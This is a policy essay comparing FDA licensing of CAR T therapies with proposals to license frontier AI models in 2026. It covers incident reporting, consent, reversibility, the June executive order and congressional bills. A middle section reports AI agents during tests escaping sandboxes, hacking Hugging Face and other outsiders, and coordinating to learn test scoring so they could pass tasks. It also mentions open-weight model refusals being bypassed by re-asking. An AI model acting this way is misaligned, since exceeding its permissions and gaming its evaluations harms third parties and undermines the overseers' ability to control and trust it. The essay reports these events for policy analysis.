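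New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

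California's 15-day deadline happens to match the FDA's for serious and unexpected drug reactions, but the FDA requires reports of much smaller harms, which can include a single unexpected hospital stay. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident to include harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of one incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers some cases of stolen models or loss of control in which someone dies or is injured, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Several companies disclosed in 2026 that models had broken into outside computer systems during tests, and it is unclear whether a break-in that injures nobody would meet this definition.

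The FDA detected the T-cell cancers from 22 cases spread over several years and many hospitals. None of them would have looked like a catastrophe on its own. A law that requires reports only of very serious events is useful for emergencies, but it will miss the smaller cases that might reveal a pattern. A lower threshold, however, could send thousands of trivial reports to an office with few experts. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the choices California still has to make. A sensible compromise would be to require immediate reports of severe incidents and quarterly counts of lesser ones in standard categories, along with the amount of use, so that the state could calculate rates.

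Deadlines also cannot help with incidents that the developer never notices, and a company that looks less carefully will have less to report. Audits could correct for this if auditors can search the developer's records themselves. Suppose the developer finds 40 incidents in a set of records, and an auditor who searches the same records independently finds 25, of which 10 are on the developer's list. The developer has found 10 of the auditor's 25, or 40%. If it found the same share of all incidents, the total is about

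40 × 25/10 = 100.

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. An auditor can estimate the total number of incidents in the same way, by counting how many incidents from one search turn up in a second. The estimate is too low if both searches find the same obvious incidents and miss the same subtle ones, so the auditor should use different filters and read some randomly chosen conversations. An auditor who receives only the developer's list of incidents cannot make this estimate.

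## Who bears the risk, and whether a release can be undone

Monitoring after approval can find a danger only once it has hurt someone. With CAR T therapy, the patients exposed to that danger had agreed to treatment because their cancer would probably kill them. Healio's *FDA approves Kymriah as first chimeric antigen receptor T-cell therapy* (2017) reports that more than 90% of patients with the disease Kymriah was first approved to treat died within five years. Stephan Grupp, who led the ELIANA trial, told Healio that existing treatments did nothing for this group.

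FDA rules dating from 1988 allow for this. The regulations, as published in the eCFR, are based on the recognition that doctors and patients generally accept greater risks from products for life-threatening or severely debilitating illnesses than for milder ones. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the FDA must weigh the benefits of a drug for these illnesses against its "known and potential risks". In 2017, the possibility that the inserted gene would cause cancer was one such potential risk.

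The ethical principle behind the first CAR T approvals can be put as follows. A regulator may let a person take a serious and partly unknown risk if:

- their illness is likely to kill or severely disable them;
- no satisfactory treatment remains;
- the same person stands to gain, and the likely gain outweighs the risk;
- they agree after hearing what doctors know and do not know.

Many of the first Kymriah patients were children, whose parents decided for them. FDA rules normally allow research that exposes a child to substantial risk only if the child may benefit directly, so the third condition matters most where consent is weakest. The same is true in emergencies. In 1996 the FDA began to allow some research on people who cannot consent in time, such as those whose hearts have stopped. Researchers must consult the local community and publicise the study beforehand, and participants must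 still stand to benefit.

Consent also doesn't replace a doctor's judgement. When a patient asks for an experimental therapy outside a trial, the American Medical Association advises doctors to check first whether a satisfactory alternative exists.

### Earlier treatment and autoimmune disease

CAR T therapy has since moved to patients who have other options. The FDA's 2018 licence for Kymriah in lymphoma covered only adults who had already had at least two treatments (Kurlander, 2018, *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action Template*). In 2022 the agency licensed Yescarta and Breyanzi for some lymphoma patients after only one. Those patients could have had more chemotherapy and a transplant, which cures some people, so the second condition no longer clearly held.

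Patients who had another treatment available could still consent to CAR T therapy, but they needed to know how the two compared, and only a randomised trial could show that reliably. In the BELINDA trial, for example, patients agreed to a chance of receiving Kymriah instead of standard care, and those assigned to Kymriah did no better than those assigned to standard care.

Myeloma is a harder case. In the randomised trial of Carvykti in patients who had had one to three previous treatments, 14% of the Carvykti group died within ten months, against 12% of the comparison group. The Carvykti group did better in the longer term, and the FDA approved this earlier use of the therapy in April 2024. A patient with several treatments left may reasonably accept a higher risk of dying this year for a better chance of being alive in five years, but the parents of a dying child face a different choice.

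Autoimmune disease tests the first condition. Kyverna's miv-cel, still awaiting an FDA decision in mid-November 2026, is for stiff person syndrome, a rare disease that causes painful spasms and can leave people unable to walk. The FDA has approved diazepam to help relieve the spasms, but no drug for the underlying autoimmune disease. The 1988 rules cover severe disability as well as death, so the principle can extend to stiff person syndrome. It would be much harder to apply to someone with mild lupus that ordinary drugs control.

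Suppose a treatment kills 3% of patients, roughly the share of treated ELIANA patients whose deaths involved cytokine release syndrome. If 90% of patients would otherwise die within five years, a treatment that works in half of them is clearly worth that risk. If only 5% would die, even a perfect cure would save at most five patients in a hundred and kill three, so relief from disability would have to provide almost all of the justification. The 3% is probably too high for autoimmune patients, who have tended to have milder reactions, but they also have more years ahead in which a secondary cancer could appear.

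### People who never agreed

Users of an AI model can consent to some of its risks. A person who asks a chatbot for tax advice knows, or could be told, that the answer may be wrong. But if a criminal uses the model to break into a hospital's computers, the criminal benefits at the expense of patients, who had no desperate need for the model and never agreed to the risk. The developer's terms of service cannot provide the patients' consent, because those terms bind only the user.

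The principle behind the first CAR T approvals therefore can't justify licensing a frontier model whose main dangers fall on outsiders. In medicine, the principle also justifies the trials before a licence, but in 2026 several AI companies discovered that their own trials were harming outsiders too.

### What happened in the 2026 tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, partly to decide what safeguards they would need. The models ran with reduced safeguards in an environment that was supposed to cut them off from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and published some private test data. They also took over an application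 belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and later gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on the 19th, and the company connected the two events the next day. An internal team had seen early signs of the behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious it was.

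OpenAI let Wijk and Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they examined about 1,300 records of individual AI agents. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. They seem to have joined it mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could pass tasks that many of them judged impossible. The break-in could not have raised their scores, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to get round.

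Wijk and colleagues had limited time and relied heavily on AI to read the records. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded some of the questions a regulator would ask first, including whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the report, although the researchers say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and attributed the behaviour to misalignment, meaning that the models acted against their developer's intentions. It isolated the main model and delayed some training.

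The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases among about 141,000 test runs in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In one case, a model reached several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used what it obtained to enter a security company's systems. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything.

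Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. After a longer study, it now describes the behaviour as misaligned, because the models explained away evidence that their targets were real and pursued the task recklessly. When researchers rebuilt the most worrying case with stronger hints that it was real, Claude Mythos 5 still carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no concealment, no cooperation between agents and no goals beyond the assigned tasks. It also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. METR has agreed to investigate all four independently.

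METR (2026) reported at the end of August that a first scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. But a test can reach outsiders even without a mistaken connection. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers deliberately gave it access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

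### Permission to run the trial

The patients in the CAR T trial ELIANA bore nearly all of its risk, and an ethics committee had reviewed what they would be told. Hugging Face, by contrast, had not agreed to take part in anything, and its chief executive, Clement Delangue, had to ask for amends after the attack. He requested full disclosure and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

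A licence that controlled only public release would not have prevented this, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage. American drug law also covers testing before approval. A company must submit its plan to the FDA before it gives an experimental drug to people, then normally wait 30 days, and the agency can stop a trial it considers too dangerous. An AI regulator would need similar authority over hazardous tests. It could require proof that the test environment is isolated, monitoring by someone who can stop the run, and prompt notice to anyone affected. The January incident came to light only in August, so developers would also have to search their records regularly rather than wait for a complaint.

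Safety and accuracy would still conflict under such rules. Developers switch off safeguards during these tests to find out what the underlying model can do. Leaving the safeguards on makes outsiders safer, but the result may understate the danger, and a regulator could then license the model based on that result.

### Vaccines, antibiotics and the cost of delay

Supporters of AI licensing can reply that medicines also endanger people who don't take them. Every course of antibiotics can help resistant bacteria spread to others. In its last years of use in the United States, which ended in 2000, the live polio vaccine caused about eight cases of paralysis a year, some in people who had caught the vaccine virus from a recently vaccinated child. Even CAR T labels include a small precaution to protect others, an instruction that patients not donate blood or organs.

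This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that regulators must never license a product without the consent of everyone it could harm. It also points to a different precedent, the live polio vaccine. Officials accepted it because it protected whole communities, including many people who never took it, and because they could count the cases of paralysis per million doses, whereas nobody has comparable figures for a severe AI accident. Carpenter and Ezell add that infectious disease specialists know many of the warning signs for biological products whose risks can spread.

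Medicine also offers a fairer way to compensate injured outsiders. In 1986 Congress created a fund for people injured by vaccines that also covers people who caught polio from someone else's vaccination. An AI law could make developers pay into a similar fund, so that a victim like Hugging Face would not have to negotiate with the company whose models attacked it. The fund would be of little use after a catastrophe, because it could not compensate the people killed.

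The other reply is that delay also harms people. If the FDA had waited two more years for longer follow-up on Kymriah, some children who are now alive would have died. Delaying a better AI model would harm people it would have correctly diagnosed or whose software it would have secured, and they didn't consent to the delay either. An AI regulator has to count these people, but most of them can use the previous model in the meantime, whereas a child with relapsed leukaemia usually had no comparable substitute for Kymriah.

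Comparing total lives saved and lost doesn't settle who may be put at risk. A model might save 1,000 lives a year among its users but carry a 1% chance each year of an accident that kills 50,000 other people. That risk amounts to 500 expected deaths a year, so releasing the model would save more lives than it takes, on average. But the release would be unacceptable under the principle used for Kymriah, because the people who might die never agreed to the risk and would get nothing in return.

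That principle, applied strictly, would also forbid chemical plants and air travel over cities. Regulators of hazardous industries instead set limits on risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has treated an annual risk of death of one in 1,000 as the most that workers should normally face, but sets the limit for the public at one in 10,000 because the public has not chosen the danger. Under its separate limit for disasters, the chance of an accident at a single site killing at least 50 people should be no more than one in 5,000 a year. The imaginary model's chance of causing a disaster would be fifty times that limit, even though the risk to any one American would be tiny. This kind of limit fits frontier AI better than patient consent does, but a regulator can apply it only if someone can estimate the probability of a disaster.

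### Withdrawing, stopping and undoing

The damage from a mistaken approval depends on what the regulator can reverse. Withdrawing a licence removes the legal right to supply the product, but it may neither stop new use nor undo the effects of past use.

| | Withdrawing the licence | Stopping new use | Undoing past exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAR T cells already infused | Possible | Easy, because the company makes each dose to order | Not possible, though drugs can suppress some cells or their effects |
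| Hosted AI model | Possible | Possible for every user at once | Not possible for stolen data, harmful advice or other results |
| Open-weight AI model | Possible, but binds only those within reach of the law | Possible for lawful businesses, not for private copies | Not possible, and old copies can cause new harm |
| Stolen AI model | No effect on the thief | Possible only if investigators find every copy | Not possible, and old copies can cause new harm |

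Doctors cannot remove CAR T cells from a patient. They can often suppress the cells with steroids, and some experimental versions carry an extra gene that lets a drug kill them. If the FDA withdrew Kymriah, the patients already treated would need monitoring, but they couldn't pass their cells on to anyone else.

A hosted model runs only on computers that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can switch it off for everyone within minutes. The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable showed that this can happen to a leading model. In this respect, a hosted model is easier to withdraw than any medicine. But the developer would find it hard to switch off a model that hospitals and businesses relied on, and a regulator might hesitate to order it, much as the FDA struggled for years to remove Makena. Switching off the model also doesn't recover data it has already helped someone steal.

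An open-weight model is different because anyone may have a copy. The British institute AISI calls the risk from releasing a dangerous one "persistent and irreversible" in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them, repair the safeguards or withdraw the model. The model's built-in safeguards may not last either. AISI got past the occasional refusals of DeepSeek V4-Pro, a leading open-weight model, by asking again. In tests by the non-profit SaferAI, another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

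Theft has much the same result, except that fewer people have the model at first. A thief may keep it secret for profit or espionage, which gives the authorities some chance of containing it but makes it harder to know who has it.

The danger from a copy of a model can shrink with time. A model that is good at attacking today's software becomes less useful to criminals as software owners fix the flaws it can find. Help with making a biological weapon would stay dangerous for much longer, because the human body's vulnerabilities can't be fixed the way software flaws can.

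A regulator should therefore license hosted and open-weight release separately. The same model can pass the test for early approval when its developer hosts it and fail when anyone can download it, because the irreversible harm, K, is larger once the model can be downloaded. The developer could offer the model as a hosted service first and apply to publish the parameters later, with evidence from actual use. Users would then have to wait for the benefits of open weights, which AISI notes include keeping their data private, protection from sudden changes by the developer and the ability to do some kinds of safety research.

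### When the same capability appears elsewhere

Very few Americans will receive a CAR T therapy that the FDA refuses. China has licensed several CAR T products that the FDA has not, but an American who wants one has to travel to a hospital that offers it. If an AI regulator refuses a model, however, a foreign developer may publish an equally capable one within months, which Americans could download at home.

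The estimates of that delay vary with what researchers measure.

| Source | Date of finding | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks on networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Combined score for hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Combined score for general capability | 4 months on average |

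AISI found that the gap, which was 6 to 10 months in 2025, had narrowed. Its newer range reflects two kinds of test. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched one from about seven months earlier. The later hacking estimate, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. The general lag in Epoch AI's index was about three months in October 2025 and has averaged four since January 2026. These figures show a short gap but no clear trend.

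Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight progress has overtaken the debate about restricting a single closed model, but this was an overstatement in June. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it appeared, but still significantly behind the strongest closed American models. AISI also warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open-weight models would match the jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

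The lag is also measured retrospectively. Researchers take today's best open-weight model and ask when a closed model first reached that level. A regulator wants to know when an open-weight model will match the closed model it is about to refuse. That could take longer than the measured lag if the closed model is an unusually large advance, or if open-weight developers learn partly from the outputs of closed models, because a refusal would deprive them of those outputs.

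Even so, refusing a model with dangerous hacking skills would probably buy months rather than years, and those months are valuable only if defenders use them. Suppose that organisations with early access to the refused model can fix 20% of the remaining serious flaws each month. After four months they will have fixed

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%,

and after seven months

1 − 0.8⁷ ≈ 79%.

If the regulator keeps the model from everyone, defenders may fix far fewer software flaws and the delay will achieve little. A regulator that refuses a release should therefore normally still allow restricted access for people who can repair software, as in Project Glasswing.

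Defenders must also get fixes to users faster. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received them, for roughly $1,000 each. Anyone can already download that model, so licensing decisions about newer models would not remove the threat.

Open-weight models' lag in hacking ability is poor evidence about other dangers, because AISI tested only hacking and says its results do not carry over to other capabilities. If open-weight models were years behind in a dangerous area of biology, refusing to license a closed model would protect people for years. If they had already caught up, refusing would prevent little extra misuse of that kind, though the regulator might still have good reasons to refuse a model that breaks out of its test environment.

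## US government review of frontier models in 2026 and the proposals for a licence

Congress had passed no law for licensing frontier models by December 2026, but the US government still influenced when two American companies could offer their best models. It used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, and reportedly a direct request from the White House. Both interventions followed an executive order that had promised a voluntary process.

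### The June order

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, already tested models by agreement with their developers. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, and it announced others with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). President Trump was due to sign an order on AI on 21 May but cancelled the event. Fortune (2026) reports that he disliked the text and did not want anything to hinder America's lead over China. He signed a revised order on 2 June. The revision cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

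Section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs several agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models reach that level, after consulting other officials. Only cyber capability counts, so under the order's wording, the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model.

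The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

The early access is meant for cyber defence. The order sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, and directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. This part of the order may matter more than the review itself, since a delay helps only if defenders use the time.

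Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. Less than a month earlier, Kevin Hassett of the White House had compared the process he wanted with drug approval. Two clauses near the end of the order received less attention. One leaves intact any power an agency already has under other laws, and the other says the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court.

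### A framework that stayed private

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. Days before the deadline, the definition of a frontier model and the details of the review were still unclear (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). On 3 August the White House announced that it had met the deadline but would not publish the framework. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the cyber test and its threshold but not the framework, though an official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

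Some of the contents leaked the next day. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. Models under review stay in high-security environments, only some government employees may use them, and logs record who does. Officials from several agencies take part, and no single office is in charge. The government also encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release.

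The framework excludes open-weight models, even though the danger they pose is a reason to include them, since nobody can recall a model that anyone can download. The exclusion is partly practical, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and their developers would have little reason to volunteer. It also leaves out any American company that plans to publish a model's parameters.

The secrecy favours the companies that helped with the draft. A smaller developer cannot tell whether its next model will be covered or who the trusted partners are (see also Fortune, 2026). By September, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was asking the White House to publish the framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The framework was still private on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13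 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still did not know.

The administration has continued to prefer agreements to rules. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord (The News International, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*, 2026). The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). An order signed the same day replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

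### Claude Fable and GPT-5.6

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 a week after the June order. Later that month the Commerce Department sent the company an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get an export licence for a particular item, without a published rule. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the letter covered Fable and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos, and followed a discovery that users could bypass the models' safeguards.

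Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so the restriction covered foreigners living in America as well as customers abroad. The Cato Institute, which opposes licensing, writes that Anthropic found the restriction so hard to enforce that it saw no choice but to shut the models down. Fable returned some weeks later, after private talks with the White House, with new, stricter safeguards that passed more requests to weaker models.

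The government may have had a good reason to act, because Fable's public release depended on its safeguards. But outsiders cannot judge how serious the problem was. According to the Cato Institute, another private organisation raised the problem, the government gave its evidence verbally, and no expert report followed. Anthropic said it had tested the model with officials beforehand and that they had assured it the model was safe.

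The Biden administration wrote an export rule for the parameters of advanced closed models in January 2025, and the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply. The Cato Institute therefore overstates the surprise when it adds that nobody in the industry could have expected export controls. In June 2026, the government applied these controls for the first time to a model that was already on sale.

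OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also released late, reportedly because the White House asked for a delay. This is weaker evidence of government control because a company can agree to a request for its own reasons. However, a company that had just seen a competitor lose its leading product might find the request hard to refuse.

The FDA also has to act quickly on incomplete evidence. It can stop a drug trial by telephone, but its rules require it to explain why in writing within 30 days. A company that answers every point can expect a reply within 30 days of its answer. Commerce could have restricted Fable just as quickly and still explained the decision by the end of July.

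### Is it a licence?

The administration's case that it has created no licence rests first on the text of the order, which rules out mandatory licensing. On the day of signing, the White House said in a statement that developers would share models voluntarily. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as a cybersecurity measure. The law firm WilmerHale, in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, likewise reads the order as giving the government no veto and letting developers decide when to release. The administration could add that export control is a separate power that Congress granted years ago and the June order expressly leaves unchanged.

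Other lawyers were less sure that the process would stay voluntary. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that officials might use the review period to extract concessions, and could widen the review without notice because the threshold is secret. Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, expected that taking part might become an industry norm. WilmerHale itself thought the terms could become part of government contracts.

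The Cato Institute goes furthest, calling the arrangement a licensing system in disguise. It considers this system worse than the FDA's because Congress did not design it and companies get no published standard, public reasons or proper route of appeal. It also argues that companies will probably face retaliation if they refuse the tests.

The Fable case is weak evidence for that last point. If Anthropic did work with officials before the release, then on the Cato Institute's own view it was punished despite cooperating. The case is better evidence that passing a voluntary test gives a company no security.

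Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as requiring both tests and a veto. The June order provides for tests but gives officials no veto. The Commerce letter had much the same effect as a veto, but it has no known link to any test result. A company in Anthropic's position risks losing its market, which is the main drawback of a licensing system, but gets little of the benefit of knowing what evidence will satisfy the regulator.

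### The order beside the CAR T route

The table compares the FDA's route for CAR T products with the June order and with the export restriction on Fable.

| Feature | CAR T licence | June order | Export restriction on Fable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Acts of Congress | Presidential order, which any president can revoke | Export control law, applied by letter |
| Evidence standard | Substantial evidence of benefit, plus safety, purity and potency | Secret cyber threshold, which decides only whether a model is covered | None published |
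| Written reasons | Published reviews and approval letters | None required | None published |
| Outside advisers | Public committee for Kymriah; a stated reason for not holding one for Yescarta | None required; the NSA consults other officials | None known |
| Conditions | Listed in the approval letter | Secure handling and early access for partners | A licence before foreign nationals get access |
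| Deadline | Eight months from filing for Kymriah | Access lasts up to 30 days; no decision follows | None known for lifting it |
| Appeal | Within the FDA, then the courts | None created | Reconsideration by Commerce; limited court review |

The order's 30 days is tolerable, whereas the FDA's eight months would be longer than many frontier models last. But the FDA's deadline is for a decision, and the order doesn't call for one, so a developer could reach day 30 without learning whether the government objects.

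Some secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and criminals would learn which skills officials fear most. The government could keep the tests secret but still publish what the threshold means, for example that a model can break into a defended company network without human help. It could also appoint outside experts with security clearances to review the evidence and publish their vote.

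Court review is a harder problem. Congress exempted export controls from most of the ordinary rules for reviewing agency decisions so that presidents could act fast in foreign affairs. That exemption is easier to defend for missile parts than for a chatbot that American businesses use every day.

### Proposals for an actual licence

Calls for a statutory licence predate the order. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) discusses requiring a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps another to develop one. It treats licences as the strictest of several ways to enforce safety standards, and also recommends registration and reporting so that a regulator would know what companies were building. That year, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. According to a document from Blumenthal's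 office, the licence would depend on risk management, testing before release, and programmes for reporting harm. The body would license companies and keep information about their models, whereas an FDA licence covers a particular product.

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) develops the drug comparison in more detail. It proposes two approval gates for the largest AI projects, one before large-scale training and one before release, followed by monitoring. Drug law also has two gates, one before human trials and one before sale. But the FDA lets chemists make almost any molecule in a laboratory, because an untested molecule in a freezer is not dangerous. A gate before training is based on the assumption that a finished model is dangerous even before release, as OpenAI's models were in July.

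The training gate would be hard to run because there would be no model to test yet. The regulator would have to judge the developer's security, its plans and the behaviour of earlier models. The FDA does something similar when it relies on animal studies before a first human trial, but those studies use the drug itself. Salvador lists a similar difficulty among five main obstacles, which include specifying when a model is ready for release and running reliable experiments on it.

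Geoffrey Hinton called for an FDA-style approval system in October 2026. The Future of Life Institute had already recommended licences in 2024, under which developers would have to prove that a model was suitable for release. It also wanted independent auditors to be able to prohibit a release, a power that the FDA keeps for itself. On 4 December 2026 the institute published a draft law, the AI Threat Prevention Act. According to the institute, the draft requires independent safety testing before dangerous systems are "used or deployed" and bans the most dangerous ones.

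This draft is stricter than drug regulation in two ways. It requires independent tests, whereas the FDA lets companies run their own trials and checks the results. It also imposes a flat ban, closer to the law on heroin, which does not allow the FDA's practice of weighing risk against benefit for each product. That practice is how CAR T therapy got a licence even though it sometimes kills patients. The draft improves on proposals that start at launch by covering use as well as release, but testing a model requires running it, so the law would still need rules for the tests.

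### Bills in Congress

Several members of Congress have put forward their own plans. The table gives the parallel with drug regulation for each.

| Proposal | Stage | Main requirement | Nearest part of drug regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced September 2025 | Energy Department tests the largest models | Required testing |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks | Inspection and adverse event reports |
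| AI Kill Switch Act | Unveiled July 2026 | Government can order a shutdown | Suspension or withdrawal |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Unveiled September 2026 | Ban on superintelligence; pause on other advanced AI | Approval first, with a ban added |

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), comes closest to making tests compulsory. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the bill would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and fine developers at least $1 million a day for breaking the rules. As introduced, it would forbid developers to release a covered model without taking part in the testing programme. It sets no score that a model must reach, so it includes the testing found in approval regulation but gives the government only a weak power to block a release.

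LegisLetter calls the 10²⁶ threshold very high, but it is getting lower in practice every year. An Nvidia H100 chip manages roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training. A million of them would reach the threshold in

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 10⁶) = 250,000 seconds,

or about three days. Epoch AI's estimates put Google DeepMind's capacity at that level or higher by the end of 2025. A fixed threshold will eventually cover many ordinary models, and it already misses a smaller model that is unusually good at hacking. The June order's idea of a threshold based on what a model can do is better, if officials can measure it.

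The Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, relies on disclosure and audits. According to DLA Piper (2026), it would write CAISI into law, expand its role and give it $100 million a year. The Institute for Law & AI compares the draft's transparency rules to those in California and New York. Roll Call reports that private auditors licensed by CAISI would check large developers twice a year, and that violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft does not require a licence for the models themselves.

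The AI Kill Switch Act came days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous. Companies would have to build the technical means to comply. The bill would give a shutdown like that of Fable a clearer legal basis, but it would not reach open-weight copies.

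Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose to ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which is a low bar for the term. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the regulator would be a Cabinet-level department. The pause resembles the treatment of new drugs, which stay off the market by default. But when Congress required safety evidence for new drugs in 1938, it did not ask companies to stop research until the FDA was ready.

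Mills also lists an American AI Security Act, introduced on 18 September, which contains mandatory requirements. All of these bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. After the Democrats' large gains in the midterm elections, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised AI companies to expect more congressional oversight and to be careful about making voluntary commitments. Such caution could weaken federal policy, which relies on those commitments.

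### A self-regulator, audits and liability

Some opponents of an FDA for AI prefer a regulator run by the industry. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that most American stockbroking firms must join. It writes rules, examines its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves its rules and hears appeals. A similar body for AI could match industry salaries and update its rules without waiting for Congress.

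The small number of frontier AI developers is a problem for self-regulation. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, so no single firm has much influence over a case against another. Frontier AI has perhaps five to eight large developers, so each would be judging its closest competitors, or agreeing with them not to judge too harshly. The law also limits what a self-regulator can do. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a member before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably cannot hold that power alone. An AI self-regulator would likewise need a government agency above it with enough expertise to overrule it.

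Audits require less of the government, because an auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety plan even when nobody can say whether the model is safe. Such checks are useful for security and record keeping, but two audits a year may miss a model that is released and withdrawn between them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on OpenAI's plan for a federal framework, raises the deeper objection that the plan depends on severe-risk evaluations, comparable reports and outside audits whose methods do not yet exist. A licence would have to rely on the same tests and would do more damage when they were wrong.

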